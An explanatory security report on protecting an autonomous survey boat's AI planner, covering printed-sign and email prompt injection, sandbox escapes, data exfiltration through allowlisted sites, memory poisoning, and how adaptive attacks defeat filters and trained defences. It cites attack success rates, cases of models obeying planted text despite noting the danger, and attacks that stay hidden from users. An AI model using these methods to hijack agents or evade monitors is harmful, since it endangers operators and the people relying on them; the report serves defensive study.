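This record includes only discovered attacks, so it can't show how many air gaps held. It suggests that crossing an air gap takes far more effort than putting hidden text on a web page. ESET described the 17 toolkits it studied as the work of nation states. An air gap therefore helps a great deal against scammers and pranksters, but an operator whose client is surveying a disputed seabed should expect someone to attack through the USB drive. Technicians also board the boat every nine days with chart updates and a servicing laptop. The 21-digit record would have been safer than a drive for these visits too, because a computer has to interpret a drive's whole file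 system, including icons, before anyone chooses a file.

### Signs that a camera can read

A boat with no radio and no USB port would still take in outside text through its camera. Many robots now use vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. These models can read a sign and treat it as an instruction. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, class this separately from attacks on sensors such as cameras. The camera works and the model reads the words correctly, but it wrongly accepts them as a command.

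*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for designing such signs. A language model proposes short phrases, the attacker tries them on the target model, and an optimiser chooses the best combination of wording and colours across many images of the scene. The attacker must know the robot's standing instructions and be able to query the same model, but doesn't need access to the robot.

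The team tested how printed signs affected the commands that AI models gave a small robotic vehicle when a second one blocked its path. The correct command was to stop. OpenAI's GPT-4o commanded the vehicle to proceed in 4.3% of cases with no sign, 87.8% with a sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with a sign beside it. For InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open model, the figures were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. In one case GPT-4o's answer included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still told the vehicle to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. The researchers scored the models' answers to photographs from the vehicle's camera, so the figures are rates of dangerous commands, not crashes.

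They also ran an emergency landing in a drone simulator, where the model's choice did determine the flight. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. With a sign reading "Safe to land" on the roof with debris, it landed there in 92% of runs. In a related test on still images, the language model's phrases fooled GPT-4o in 25.5% of cases when shown in plain colours such as black and white, and in 72.8% when the full method chose the phrase and colours together. Someone holding up a handwritten order would therefore probably succeed less often than the headline figures suggest.

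Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested unoptimised notes in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*. They photographed a real robot arm's workspace containing fruit, vegetables, three coloured baskets and one of 20 printed notes, then asked three models to plan the sorting, without having a robot carry it out. The plans matched what the note called for in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A note that said "Have a nice day!" never caused a wrong placement.

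The averages combine notes with very different success rates. Those that looked like ordinary labels, such as "Common drop zone", never worked. Notes that claimed to come from an operator, the system or a safety authority worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the researchers worded the robot's task. Spelling out the sorting rule in the task made both models more vulnerable, apparently because it gave the notes a rule to replace. In nearly all the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. Most of Qwen's explanations didn't mention the notes, and Samarakoon and colleagues caution that a more conspicuous sign might work better on that model.

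In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) bypassed the camera and inserted the text directly into the model's input, to estimate what could happen if a robot read every sign perfectly. GPT-4o-mini controlled the robots in a simulated kitchen. Of 80 runs with a single robot, the paper classes 44 (55%) as full hijacks, in which the robot carried out the attacker's goal and failed at its own task. In another 10, the robot carried out the attacker's goal and also finished its own task, so an operator who checked only whether the task was finished would have missed the attack.

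The 55% needs several qualifications, even as an upper bound. In half of the runs, the researchers put the text into the operator's own instruction, which a sign could not do. The paper's totals add up only if a run counts as a full hijack when the robot broke just one of the two objects it was told to break. Even without an attack, the robot failed at the main task in three runs out of ten. The runs where the text arrived as an observation, as it would from a sign, are more relevant here. In those runs, with the three more persuasive wording styles that the team tried on both goals, the robot completed an average of 63% of the steps when the goal was to break two objects, but only 15% when it was to put a knife in a microwave, which takes four steps in order. Each of these conditions had only five runs.

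When two robots shared one call to the model, text in the first robot's observations led the second to take part in the attack in all five runs. Text in the second robot's observations never affected the first, because the model had chosen the first robot's action before reaching that text. In a fleet of survey boats with one shared planner, a sign that only one boat had seen could similarly redirect the others.

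All the models in these three studies are old or small by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may resist better. An attacker also has to put the sign where the robot will see it, and risks being seen doing so. A banner on a pier reaches only the boats that pass, while a planted web page can reach every agent that searches for a topic.

Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences. Telling the model to ignore any text in the scene reduced the attacks' success rate to 6.7% for GPT-4o, 0.3% for Gemini and zero for Qwen, though GPT-4o still obeyed two of the notes every time when its task included the sorting rule. Having the model check its plan in a separate call reduced it to 4.1%, 2.9% and zero. Painting over all text in the image before the model saw it stopped every attack but, like an air gap, this also blocks useful information. The robot didn't need to read anything for the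 sorting task, but a survey boat using the same defence couldn't read the number on a buoy.

The import pattern offers a compromise here too. Ordinary software could compare the writing on a buoy with the list of buoy numbers on the chart and pass on only a match. This works only for text listed in advance. Burbano and colleagues point to self-driving cars that already struggle with road workers holding up signs to direct traffic. No list made before the journey will contain all the text that might legitimately appear on such a sign.

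## Can malware get in, does a sandbox hold it, and can the system be cleaned afterwards?

If the survey boat keeps its satellite link on for the whole mission, malware can get in through a flaw in the software that opens a page or file, in a package the boat installs, or when an attacker gets the planner to run it.

### Three ways in

An attack on file-opening software, such as the buffer overflow in a PDF viewer described above, can work even if the boat installs nothing and no language model reads the file. The attacker needs an unpatched flaw on the boat, so installing updates promptly helps, as does converting files on an outer computer.

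A malicious package doesn't need to exploit a flaw, because installing software usually means running its author's code. Suppose the sonar fails and the planner downloads a new driver, but someone has stolen the maintainer's account and added malicious code to it. The installer will run that code with whatever permissions it has. The boat can detect a swapped file by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and comparing it with one that the operator recorded in port. A match shows that the boat has the package the operator approved, but not that the package is harmless. The operator also won't have recorded a hash for a driver that nobody expected to need.

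Persuasion works because many agents write and run short programs, for example to convert a file or add up a column of figures. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that the security company Salt Labs tested this on Manus, a general-purpose agent, by connecting it to a Gmail account and sending it an email with hidden instructions. Manus reported the email as malicious, but the researchers concluded that it had already started to follow the instructions and stopped only because a safety check flagged the action as dangerous. They then sent a harmless piece of code, disguised so that the check missed it. Manus ran the code, apparently while trying to decode the email, and warned its owner afterwards. Salt Labs says the attack no longer works.

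The test showed that a stranger's email could get code running on Manus's servers. Because the code was harmless, the test couldn't show how much damage a real attacker would have done, which depends on what the program can reach. *Manus Agent Security Risks*, a product rating by the security company Adversa AI, gives Manus a high score for potential damage because code can run with full administrator rights and unrestricted network access.

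The boat's designers might want the planner to inspect a driver before installing it. Researchers at the AI Now Institute demonstrated an attack on this use. They asked AI agents to check untrusted open-source code for security problems, and instructions planted in the code led the agents to run the attacker's commands on the host machine. A driver could therefore infect the boat during inspection, even if the boat never installed it.

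### What a sandbox shares with its host

A sandbox limits the damage when hostile code runs. It is software on a real computer, called the host, and always shares something with it, usually including some or all of the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. Programs use system calls to request services from the kernel, such as opening a file. If the shared part has a flaw, code inside the sandbox may be able to exploit that flaw to get out.

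| Type of sandbox | What it shares with the host | What one flaw can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The kernel, and whichever files the operator allows | A kernel flaw can expose the whole computer |
| Container, a group of processes with its own view of the files and network | The kernel, and the program that sets up the container | A flaw in either can expose the whole computer |
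| User-space kernel, an ordinary program that stands in for the kernel | A limited set of system calls that the stand-in makes to the real kernel | A flaw in the stand-in gives the attacker its limited permissions, so reaching the rest of the host usually takes another flaw |
| MicroVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel | The host's virtualisation software, and a program that imitates hardware such as a disk | A flaw in the machine's own kernel exposes only that machine, but one in the virtualisation software or the imitation hardware can expose the host |

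The best-known user-space kernel is Google's gVisor. *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (Voznika, 2020), a post on the project's own blog, gives the example of a newly discovered Linux flaw that let code escape from ordinary containers but not from gVisor. Voznika adds that gVisor can have flaws too.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products for running code that AI agents write. It tested each product with default settings on the same server and counted the different system calls that the product's isolation software made to the host. When the code inside loaded two large Python libraries, the container product made 62 different calls and gVisor made 41. The three microVM products made 25, 13 and 8. Each additional call exposes more kernel code that might contain a flaw. These counts include only the calls observed in the test, and an attacker could try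 others unless a filter blocks them. The filter on Firecracker, the microVM software behind one of the products, permits 55 calls, and gVisor's permits 84. The container product had no such filter.

A second test complicates the ranking. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked how many of 14 kernel features that have figured in past attacks were reachable in each product. The count was 5 for gVisor, 7 for the Firecracker product, 11 for the container, and 11 and 12 for the other two microVMs. The product with 12 had left a virtualisation interface open to the code inside. Exploiting a feature is much harder than reaching it, and in a microVM success also depends on the machine's own kernel. Still, how well a microVM isolates code depends partly on its settings.

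How quickly updates arrive also matters. The developers of the underlying software generally had a fix ready on the day they announced a flaw. Products built on that software took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt a new version, and for some installations nobody outside the company could tell how long it took.

The study assumes one operator who runs untrusted code on their own machine, which is the boat's situation. It does not cover attacks that infer secrets from tiny differences in a processor's timing.

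### The recent record of escapes

In November 2025, researchers disclosed three flaws in runc, the program that sets up containers for Docker and many other platforms. SecurityWeek reported that attackers could use them to escape a container and take full control of the host. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) explains that one of them also bypassed Linux's additional security modules, so a second layer of protection on the same kernel would not necessarily have helped. The runc developers released fixes. *CVE-2026-41579* (Sarai, 2026), published in June, announced another runc flaw, which allowed a malicious container image to alter some of the host's files. The developers rated its severity as low.

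A more serious flaw in the Linux kernel, known as Copy Fail, lets a program with ordinary rights gain full control of the kernel it runs on. It became public on 29 April 2026. The next day, CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026) warned that it affected every mainstream version of Linux with a kernel built since 2017. A working exploit was already public, and no distributor had shipped a corrected kernel. Apostol's *CISA Warns of Severe CopyFail Linux Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026) reported that attackers were using the flaw by 6 May. A survey boat that left port on 28 April would have been at sea throughout, and its operator would have had to send a temporary workaround over the satellite link.

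Code in a container runs on the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw such as Copy Fail can let that code escape the container. In a virtual machine, exploiting the same flaw takes over only the virtual machine's own kernel. Kemerer and Sarvepalli (2026), of the CERT Coordination Center in the US, confirmed that an attacker could not use Copy Fail directly to get from a virtual machine to its host.

Virtual machines have flaws of their own, often in the parts that connect them to the host. In *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), Amazon's cloud company, AWS, describes one in an optional feature of Firecracker's virtual hardware. An attacker with administrator rights inside the microVM could crash the Firecracker process and, under further conditions such as a custom kernel, might be able to run code on the host. AWS said the flaw affected none of its services and published a fix on 7 April. Almost seven weeks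 later, Andronchik and Lokhmakov listed a build of an affected version as the default for customers who install the Firecracker product on their own machines. Those customers were at risk only if they had turned on the optional feature.

Firecracker also comes with a "jailer", a program that confines Firecracker itself in case something gets out of the microVM. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) reports that the jailer also had a flaw that could let an attacker overwrite files on the host. Kata Containers, which runs containers inside virtual machines, had a problem with file sharing. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Kata-Containers/Kata-Containers package* describes a setup in which the program that shared the host's files with the guest ran with full administrator rights and no sandbox. An attacker who controlled the guest could use that program to take control of the host. OSV's *CVE-2025-2713*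 (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws, reports that ordinary users could reach restricted files in gVisor, but doesn't describe an escape.

Counting such advisories would be a poor way to measure safety, because researchers find more flaws in the software they examine most. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no published flaws for one microVM engine in their comparison. They treat this as a lack of evidence about its safety, because its developers did no regular fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks it) and no academic group had studied it.

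For the boat, a microVM with few emulated devices and no shared folders looks like the best of these choices. It needs a processor that supports virtualisation, and each microVM uses memory for its own kernel. A careful designer would still not rely on a microVM alone to protect an autopilot on the same host, and could use a separate computer or a separation kernel, which is a very small kernel built only to keep compartments apart.

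Code that stays inside its sandbox may still have a network connection. AI agents undergoing safety tests in 2026 reached outside systems or people several times. *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (Human Resources Director, 2026) describes one of these incidents.

### Rules for the network

The usual starting point is a firewall that blocks all connections into and out of the sandbox except those on an allowlist, a list of permitted addresses. The firewall has to run outside the sandbox, or malware inside could rewrite its rules.

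The sandbox is often allowed only one connection, to a proxy on the host. The proxy checks the site's name in each request against the allowlist and makes the outside connection itself. When a page is encrypted, the proxy can normally read only the site's name. To check the full address or the data the boat is sending, it has to decrypt the traffic, which works only if the browser trusts the proxy's own certificates, as in Google's synthetic web.

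The proxy should also handle name lookups. A name server that doesn't know a site's address forwards the request until it reaches a server that the site's owner controls. Malware that can look up any name can therefore hide stolen data in the name, and the domain's owner receives the data even if the firewall blocks every web page. If the proxy looks up only names on the allowlist, malware can't send data out this way.

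These rules can lapse without anyone noticing. Docker Sandboxes, a product for running AI agents, blocked one kind of outgoing message when it created a network. OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) records that it didn't reapply the block after its background program restarted, so any sandbox that still existed after the restart could send such messages to any address. A boat's computers may restart several times in nine days, so its software should test the rules after each restart by attempting a forbidden connection.

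Even when the rules hold, an allowlist controls only which sites the boat contacts. A permitted harbour site can deliver a planted instruction in a comment, and it may also be able to receive stolen data. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack on the email assistant Superhuman. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, an instruction in one message caused the assistant to send the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's Google Form. Superhuman's rules allowed images from a Google domain on which anyone can create a form. These forms store data sent in a request, even when the request looks like one for an image. Superhuman has fixed the problem.

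Broad allowlist entries cause similar trouble. OpenAI's coding agent Codex offered a ready-made allowlist of sites that programmers commonly need. Willison notes in *The Summer of Johann* that it included a Microsoft domain under which anybody can rent a server. An attacker could therefore get a permitted address for the price of a small server.

Allowing only listed complete addresses limits what malware can send out much more than allowing whole sites. Suppose the proxy permits only 40 addresses, one forecast page for each sea area. Each request then carries at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. Hourly requests for nine days add up to about 1,150 bits, leaving aside what malware could signal by delaying or skipping a request. That is far too little for the client's survey, but enough for ten random 16-character passwords if malware could read them and its author could see which pages the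 boat requests. The passwords are safer outside the sandbox, where the proxy can add one to a request after the request leaves the sandbox.

Another approach is to attach permissions to the data. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, built a system called GAAP that records which private items may go to which recipients. It stores each item under a name such as "date of birth", tracks it through the agent's steps, and works out who would see it if the agent made a particular call. Sending an email, for example, reveals its contents to the email company as well as the recipient. If the user has never approved sharing that item with that recipient, GAAP stops to ask the user and saves the answer. It also logs disclosures, so if the user has given an airline their passport number, GAAP treats the airline's reply as containing the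 number, because it may.

GAAP blocked every disclosure attack the team tried and reduced the share of tasks completed by up to 10%. Its confidentiality guarantee holds even if an attacker completely controls the language model, but it depends on correct descriptions of what each tool reveals and on sensible answers from the user. The boat's operator could decide in port that the weather service may see the boat's position and that only the client's server may receive the survey. GAAP protects only confidentiality, so it would not stop the boat from acting on a planted instruction to wait at a certain position.

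### How Google combines the layers in Gemini

Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes how the company protects its assistant Gemini when it browses, runs code and works on a user's files. In its example, a user with a surprisingly high electricity bill of $389 asks Gemini to look through the utility's website and past bills in their email.

Gemini does the work in a microVM in Google's cloud. When it reaches the utility's sign-in page, it hands the browser over to the user, and Google's password manager can fill in a saved password without showing it to the model. Before any email or web page reaches the planner, classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories) scan it for planted instructions. The model that reads it then runs its own checks. Google expects some instructions to get past both, so fixed rules outside the model limit which addresses Gemini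 can open or send information to. If a fake advertisement in the inbox causes the planner to try to send private details to an unknown site, these rules should block the request.

Gemini then writes programs to extract the figures from the bills. A component called Policy Guardian inspects every command, script and file change before it takes effect. Simple rules quickly approve routine operations, and a language model judges the doubtful ones against the user's request and the session history. Policy Guardian can block a command, ask the user, or have the planner find a safer method. These checks also help when there is no attacker, for instance if an earlier step fails and the planner tries to work around it with a command that affects far too many files.

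Before Gemini changes anything on an outside website or service, another component, the Action Safety Agent, compares the proposed action with the original request and the steps so far, and asks the user to confirm if the consequences could be serious. It does this even if the user has told Gemini always to allow that site.

Policy Guardian checks actions before they run, which addresses the fault Salt Labs found in Manus, where the warning came after the code had run. But it relies on a language model for harder decisions, and text that has misled the planner might also mislead that model, especially if some of the text is in the session history. Persuasive text can't change the outbound rules, but they are vulnerable when an attacker can also use a permitted site, as in the Superhuman case. Google says its testers planted instructions in documents, emails and web pages before launch, but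 it gives no figures for how many got through or how often the checks blocked legitimate work.

Several of these layers assume that a user is nearby. If the survey boat's planner requests confirmation at three in the morning, perhaps nobody will answer. Refusing by default is sensible for software downloads, but the boat could sink if the refused action is a run for shelter. The designers would have to decide in advance which of the boat's actions can wait for an answer.

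Google concedes that the agent still has to process untrusted content inside the sandbox. All sandboxes have this limit, because they restrict what code can reach but don't change what the model reads. Even in a flawless microVM, the boat's planner could obey an instruction planted in a port notice and send steering commands through the interface designed for them, without anything escaping the sandbox. Whether training can make the planner ignore the instruction is a separate question.

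### Throwing the environment away

After an infection, deleting a sandbox is easier than repairing it. The boat could start a new microVM from a fixed master image for every lookup, pass the result to its internal systems and then delete the microVM. Malware from Monday's forecast page would be gone before Tuesday's lookup, unless it had escaped to the host. It could still do harm during Monday's lookup. Deleting the microVM would also erase any useful data stored in it, such as a session on the port's booking site.

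When work has to continue from one lookup to the next, the boat can use snapshots. A snapshot is a copy of the virtual machine's disk, and often its memory, at one moment. Restoring it discards every change made to the virtual machine since then. The operator has to pick a snapshot from before the infection, which is hard if the malware lay idle for a few days. An old snapshot also brings back old software, so the page that infected the machine can do so again unless someone fixes the flaw before reconnecting.

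Verified boot protects the host's software. When the computer starts, code that nobody can rewrite checks a digital signature on the next program to load. That program checks the kernel, and the kernel can check the remaining system files. If a check fails, the computer stops or loads a backup copy. Malware that has altered the system files therefore can't survive a restart unnoticed, and malware that exists only in working memory disappears when the power goes off. But software with a valid signature can contain the flaw that let the attacker in. The signatures also can't cover files that change in normal use, such as the mission log and the planner's notes.

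### Poisoned memory

Many agents keep notes between tasks, and an attacker can plant a false one. The false note can then mislead the agent without any malware running, and reinstalling every program on the boat would not help if the operator then copied the old notes back.

In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, written for the security company Forcepoint, Faizan illustrates this with a travel assistant. An attacker publishes a page of advice about travel disruption and hides a line near the bottom naming the attacker's company as the official provider for emergency bookings. The assistant's browser tool extracts all the text, hidden or not, and the assistant saves the line as a useful fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the attacker's company.

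Faizan calls the demonstration a concept, and it is a simplified simulation with no language model. The program saves any text that matches a few fixed phrases, and the hidden text contains those phrases, so the attack is bound to work. The simulation shows the steps of the attack clearly but gives no evidence of how often it would succeed against a real assistant. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

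The best evidence here on how often attacks succeed comes from *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The team tried to plant false memories in personal agents that read their owner's email. The attacker could send only one email and got no feedback. An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, didn't reveal this in its reply to the user, and behaved differently because of it in a later session. The team trained a language model to write the emails by having it practise on the team's own imitation agent. The attack succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases (87.5%) on the agent OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 (71.4%) on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code tools and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

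The researchers chose the cases, and they assumed that users do not watch the agent's intermediate steps or read through its memory. Both assumptions fit a boat that works alone for nine days. The attack also worked on agents that store their memory in a database instead of text files, and it still worked against the defences they tested.

Companies already do something similar for advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant a recommendation in an AI assistant's memory. Clicking a button labelled "Summarize with AI" opened the assistant with a ready-made request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses, and software for making such buttons is freely available. Microsoft didn't measure how many of these memories were saved, and says the effect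 varied between assistants and over time. It also says that an assistant that has learned to trust a site may trust the comments on it too. If the boat's system saved a note that a harbour's website is always reliable, every later comment there would be more dangerous.

Faizan proposes giving each memory a risk score before the agent saves or uses it. The score would rise if the text came from an unknown website, contained phrases such as "from now on", introduced a new contact, touched on a sensitive subject such as payments, or contradicted an existing memory. The simulation uses a simpler score, in which a memory gets 25 points if the user hasn't confirmed it and 25 more for each kind of suspicious wording, and the agent rejects it at 50. The boat would reject an accurate note that the harbour office is the contact for berths, because "contact" is one of the suspicious words. It would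 accept a false note that the east channel is six metres deep at low tide, because the note contains no suspicious wording and scores only 25. The full proposal might catch the false depth by comparing it with the chart, if the chart covers the channel.

Microsoft advises users to review what their assistant has saved, delete entries they don't recognise, and clear the memory from time to time. The boat's operator could do this after every mission. The operator's notes would stay in a file that the planner can read but not change. Everything the planner added at sea would go into a second file, with the source and time of each entry, and the operator would erase that file in port except for entries that a person had checked. The boat would learn more slowly, since a person would have to approve each lesson before it carried over to the next mission.

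### Bringing the boat home

Reinstalling the software also doesn't make a stolen password safe. If malware has copied the password for the operator's servers, the attacker can use it from anywhere until the operator cancels it, even after the boat's software has been reinstalled. Credentials that expire at the end of each mission limit the damage even when nobody notices the theft, though an attacker may still have several days to use them. If the client's survey has leaked, the operator can't make it private again.

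The boat may also have sent messages, booked berths or paid for a fake licence, and these actions remain in effect until someone reverses them. Files it has already sent ashore can carry malware to the computer that opens them.

This matters most when the boat returns to its home port, because any malware it picked up during nine days on the open internet could spread to the operator's other computers if the boat were plugged into the office network. The staff should first cancel the boat's credentials, so that nothing on board can use them to log in. They should then connect the boat to a separate network that reaches only one receiving computer, which copies the logs and the planner's notes for inspection before anyone erases them.

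The outgoing survey data can go through the same kind of conversion as the incoming forecasts. Each sounding becomes a short record of position, time and depth, which crosses a one-way gateway to the office. As with the forecasts, a wrong value can still get through.

After that, the staff erase the boat's computers and reinstall everything from a master copy that has never been to sea. They install the latest updates, test the network rules and load new credentials for the next mission. They should do this even if the boat seems healthy, because Zhang and colleagues counted the attacks they tested as successful only if they stayed hidden. If the inspection shows that the planner saved a false note on the third day, the staff also have to review what the boat did on the remaining six days, including the pages it fetched, the messages it sent and any stretch of seabed it skipped.

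## Can a model learn to ignore instructions in what it reads?

A sandbox can't stop the survey boat's planner from obeying a planted port notice, so developers also try to make the model itself ignore such instructions. In several published tests, fewer than 1% of attack attempts succeed against some recent models. No method yet guarantees that a model will resist a persistent attacker.

### Why planted instructions work

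A language model takes its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. When the planner has to choose an action, the sequence contains the operator's standing instructions, the task for this mission, the planner's earlier actions and everything its tools have returned, including the text of the port notice. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe the input at step *t* roughly as

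*H*ₜ = (*s*, *u*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁),

where *s* stands for the standing instructions, *u* for the user's task, each *a* for an action and each *o* for what came back from a tool. The model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the whole of *H*ₜ. Anyone who can write part of an *o* can therefore shift the probabilities. The planted text also stays in the sequence, so a notice that the planner read at step 3 can still affect step 30.

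Developers mark the parts of the model's input, for example with a special token that opens the user's turn. But these markers are just more tokens in the sequence. The model has learned from examples how much weight to give them, and nothing outside the model enforces the difference. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites research reporting that a model may internally represent planted text as the user's if the text imitates the user's style, even when it sits inside the markers for a tool's output. The stronger this confusion, the more likely the attack is to succeed.

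Databases once had a similar weakness. Programmers fixed it by sending commands and data separately, so the database never executes the data. An ordinary language model receives instructions and data through the same input.

The operator wouldn't want the boat's planner to ignore every instruction in outside text. Port notices consist largely of instructions, such as an order to keep 500 metres clear of a dredger, and the planner should follow the genuine ones. The model therefore has to judge whether following an instruction serves the operator's task.

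The model also has to keep working. In a jailbreak, where the user is seeking the forbidden output, the model only needs to refuse. A planner that stops at every suspicious notice resists prompt injection but doesn't finish the survey. He and colleagues therefore measure how often attacks succeed, how often the agent finishes its user's task under attack, and how often it finishes when there is no attack.

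### Marking, ranking, training and filtering

The simplest defences change only the text around the untrusted content. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model which to follow. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the request is the last thing the model reads.

Another approach is to train the model to prioritize instructions by their source. In the "instruction hierarchy" that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024, the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank text from tools. The training examples contain conflicts between the levels, and the model learns to follow the higher one. It still has to infer the level of each piece of text from the input sequence, and an attacker can write text that imitates a higher level.

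Developers also train models on attacks. Some train the model to respond to a contaminated page with the actions it would have taken on a clean one. Others use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and receives a reward that depends on the result. Anthropic trains Claude this way on simulated web pages that contain planted instructions, and rewards it for recognising the instructions and refusing to follow them.

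Developers can also add classifiers outside the model. These can scan incoming text, as Google's do for Gemini, and check each action the model proposes. Checking actions may catch an attack that got past both the incoming filter and the model.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains why incoming filters usually miss well-developed attacks. The most effective attacks increasingly resemble confidence tricks played on office staff. In OpenAI's example, an email about a company restructuring includes an instruction for the assistant to submit an employee's details to a "compliance validation system". In testing, this attack worked half the time with one particular user request. A filter would have to recognise that the email was false, often without the context to do so. A forged port notice ordering the boat to wait at a certain position would be just as hard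 to detect from its wording.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Those evaluations mainly used fixed collections of known attacks or weak automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises to get past a particular defence. In each round, the attacker tries a batch of texts on the defended system, scores the results and uses the scores to write the next batch.

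The attack texts came from three automated methods and an online competition with more than 500 participants. One method calculated which changes in wording would move the model towards the attacker's goal, another trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and the third used a language model to alter the most promising texts. For each defence, the team chose the attack it thought most likely to work.

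Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks for agents with tools such as email and banking. The adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the attacker's task as an access check that the agent had to complete before the user's task. Repeating the user's request is little help against this, because the attacker's task appears to be a step in carrying out that request.

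Two of the defences, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, trained models against prompt injection. StruQ failed in every case tested, often because the attacker's text imitated a system message. Meta-SecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive search raised it to 96%. *PISmith* (2026) presents an attacking model, trained by reinforcement learning, that also often succeeded against an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign. Fixed and search-based attacks had little effect in that study, so a developer who tested only those would have judged the defence sound.

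Filters did little better. The adaptive search got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one to summarise the tools' output. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the instruction to make it probably came from that output. The attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about this check, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew and wrote an instruction that had no effect if the task was a summary.

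The rest of the twelve included defences against jailbreaks, which matter less for the boat. The percentages also don't show how much work an attack takes. The team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, when testing filters, let the attack see the filter's confidence score. A stranger who posts one comment on a harbour website doesn't get that feedback, but an attacker can practise beforehand on any publicly available model or filter. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, which made up most of those researchers had found on the open web.

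On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants between them succeeded in all of them. Passing an automated test is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist an attack by a skilled person.

### When a larger collection of attacks makes a weaker defence

A natural defence is to have a program find thousands of successful attacks and train the model on all of them. He et al. tested whether training on attacks from a more successful program produces a better defence. They ran two published programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open models on 560 practice tasks. They then trained each model on each collection of attacks, once by reinforcement learning and once by copying clean behaviour.

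The researchers tested the eight resulting models on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three kinds of attack not used in training. Two of the attacks adapted over roughly 250 attempts per task. The table shows the result for whichever attack did best.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 hijacked (27.5%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
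| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 (25.0%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 8 of 40 (20.0%) |

PISmith found more attacks on both models, but its collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. Most of the evidence comes from the first row, where PISmith supplied 7,132 attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282. The other differences are only one or two tasks, and for Llama the two collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671). Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the percentages overstate how often an ordinary task would go wrong.

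He and colleagues suggest that the attack programs had found a few tricks and kept rewording them. To check this, they had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, reduced the descriptions to a list of basic strategies, and scored how well the list explained unseen attacks. For both programs, the score soon stopped rising. They did not check the scoring model against human judges.

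Large developers have had the same problem. Damianakis and Psounis report that GPT-Red, OpenAI's attack program, converged on a narrow class of strategies when trained against a single defender. They also cite another 2026 paper, by L. He and colleagues, in which adding attacks based mostly on two templates raised the success rate of an unseen kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

PIPETTE gives its attack program an extra reward for successful attacks that known strategies don't explain. PIPETTE then trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Fixed attacks almost never worked on the trained agents, and adaptive attacks hijacked at most 4 of the 40 tasks on the three models tested with them. The attacker was a small model, and He and colleagues say that an attacker with a larger budget might do better.

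Training can also make an agent less useful. Before training, Qwen3-4B finished 61.9% of the AgentDojo tasks that contained no attack. After learning to copy clean behaviour, it finished 49.5% or 53.6%, depending on the collection. Llama fell from 40.2% to about 16%. The researchers think the models may have learned to stop whenever they read anything phrased as a command, which would be a serious fault in a boat that reads port notices. The loss isn't inevitable, since the Qwen model trained with PIPETTE finished 65.0%.

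Filters similarly make an agent less useful when they discard a whole document. Help Net Security reports that in one attack on Qwen3-4B, the PromptGuard filter blocked slightly more attempts than PIPETTE's training did. But the agent using the filter finished its user's task only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the agent trained with PIPETTE.

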